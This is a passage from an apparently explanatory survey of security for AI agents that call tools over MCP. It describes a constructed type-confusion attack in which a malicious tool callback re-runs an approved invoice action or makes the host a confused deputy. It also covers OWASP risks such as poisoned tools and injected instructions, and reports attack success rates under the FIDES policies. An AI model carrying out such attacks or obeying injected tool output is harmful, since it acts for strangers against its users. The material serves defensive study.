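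    receipt = send_to_chat(result)     # a third party supplied this function
    mark_used(approval)
    return receipt
```

Suppose the user has approved one invoice. The host sends the invoice and passes the result to `send_to_chat`, which is supposed to display that result. A malicious version calls `run_approved` again instead. The host has not yet marked the approval as used, so it sends a second invoice. An attacker could also supply the host's own `execute` function in place of `send_to_chat`. The host would then be a confused deputy, because it would treat the tool's result as an action and carry it out without asking for approval.

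Ren and colleagues call this type confusion, because in both cases the attacker supplies a function that does not behave as its declared type promises. A type checker would reject these functions if everyone used it honestly, but a host cannot force untrusted code to follow its declared types. So they add checks that run inside the trusted code. A trusted function rejects calls from contexts that are not trusted enough, and a lock keeps untrusted code from calling back in until the first call has finished. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that under these checks an attacker who lies about types can do no more than one who doesn't.

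The host is an example they constructed, not a flaw they found in a product. Marking the approval as used before running the action would also prevent the double invoice. But any host that gives remote tools typed declarations still has to check what the server returns, even though the declarations help an honest programmer.

### Who can enforce what

Krakauer and Schaad asked how far a server's developer can deal with the risks in the MCP Top 10, a list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. For each risk they decided where the main control belongs and how reliable it can be:

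| Where the control belongs | Risks | Confidence in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Exposed secrets, permissions that grow too broad, weak authentication | High |
| Tool server | Tampered software packages, injected commands | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing logs, servers that nobody authorised | Medium |
| Protocol | Poisoned tools, subverted instructions, context that reaches the wrong party | Low |

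The developers of the file-transfer server tried to wrap outside content in markers showing its origin, but this failed because nothing in MCP carries or recognises such markers. Krakauer and Schaad concluded that only a change to the protocol could fix the last group of risks. Their evidence comes from one server, which they observed as participants, and they did not measure attack rates.

Their framework also deliberately leaves out the host, which can reduce those risks considerably. The host assembles the model's context, so under the current protocol it can pin descriptions, label each result with its source server and send untrusted text to a quarantined model. It needs protocol support for finer distinctions that only a server can make, such as whether a ticket came from the user's own staff or a stranger.

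Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues also give the host a central role in *MCP-DPT* (2026). They divide the MCP ecosystem into six layers, from the model's provider to the registries that distribute servers. For each attack, they identify the earliest layer that can prevent it and a fallback layer. They describe the host as the last programmable point before a tool runs, but find that most existing defences concentrate on the tools, with gaps at the host, in transport and in the package supply chain.

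### Does enforcement make visibility unnecessary?

Operating systems stop programs from reading one another's memory, and hardly any users think about it. One could argue that tool calls should work the same way. Most people approve dangerous requests and models sometimes follow strangers' instructions, so a design that doesn't rely on the judgment of either is safer, and once that design is in place there is little reason to show anyone the boundary. Ren and colleagues' proof offers some support, since it lets programmers write code as if everyone else's code followed the rules.

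Memory protection can use the same rule for every program, but whoever wrote the rule for `send_invoice` had to know that the `customer` argument decides who receives the invoice, that the billing company also sees the amount, and that a package running on the laptop returns text written by strangers. The tool's name, description and schema might not reveal any of this. Annotations could supply some of it if the operator trusted the server.

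The National Security Agency's guidance also begins by advising organisations to define the boundaries between agents, plugins, models and users, and to give each zone its own controls. It recommends separating tools for public data from tools that handle health or financial records. Organisations should treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, and their software should block or restrict the forwarding of any parameter whose source is unclear. This is close to information-flow control, but the guidance does not explain how a host would determine the source. The agency prefers local servers for private data. Running a server locally keeps the data off other companies' machines, but it is safe only with the sandboxing that the agency recommends separately.

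Kravchenko and colleagues' experiments show that a sound mechanism can enforce a policy that misses a boundary. When they ran Bench-Corp with two configurations of FIDES, attacks succeeded 26–35% of the time, not much less often than with no effective restrictions. They explain that the policies in these configurations did not cover several things the tasks depended on, such as the exact recipient of a message. They wrote the policies themselves, so the result does not count against FIDES in general.

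Models also benefit from seeing the boundary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies, so that it can choose actions the host will allow or ask a person for approval. When Kravchenko and colleagues stopped APPA from suggesting remedies for blocked calls, no attacks succeeded against the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, but the share of Bench-Corp tasks it completed fell from 88% to 35%.
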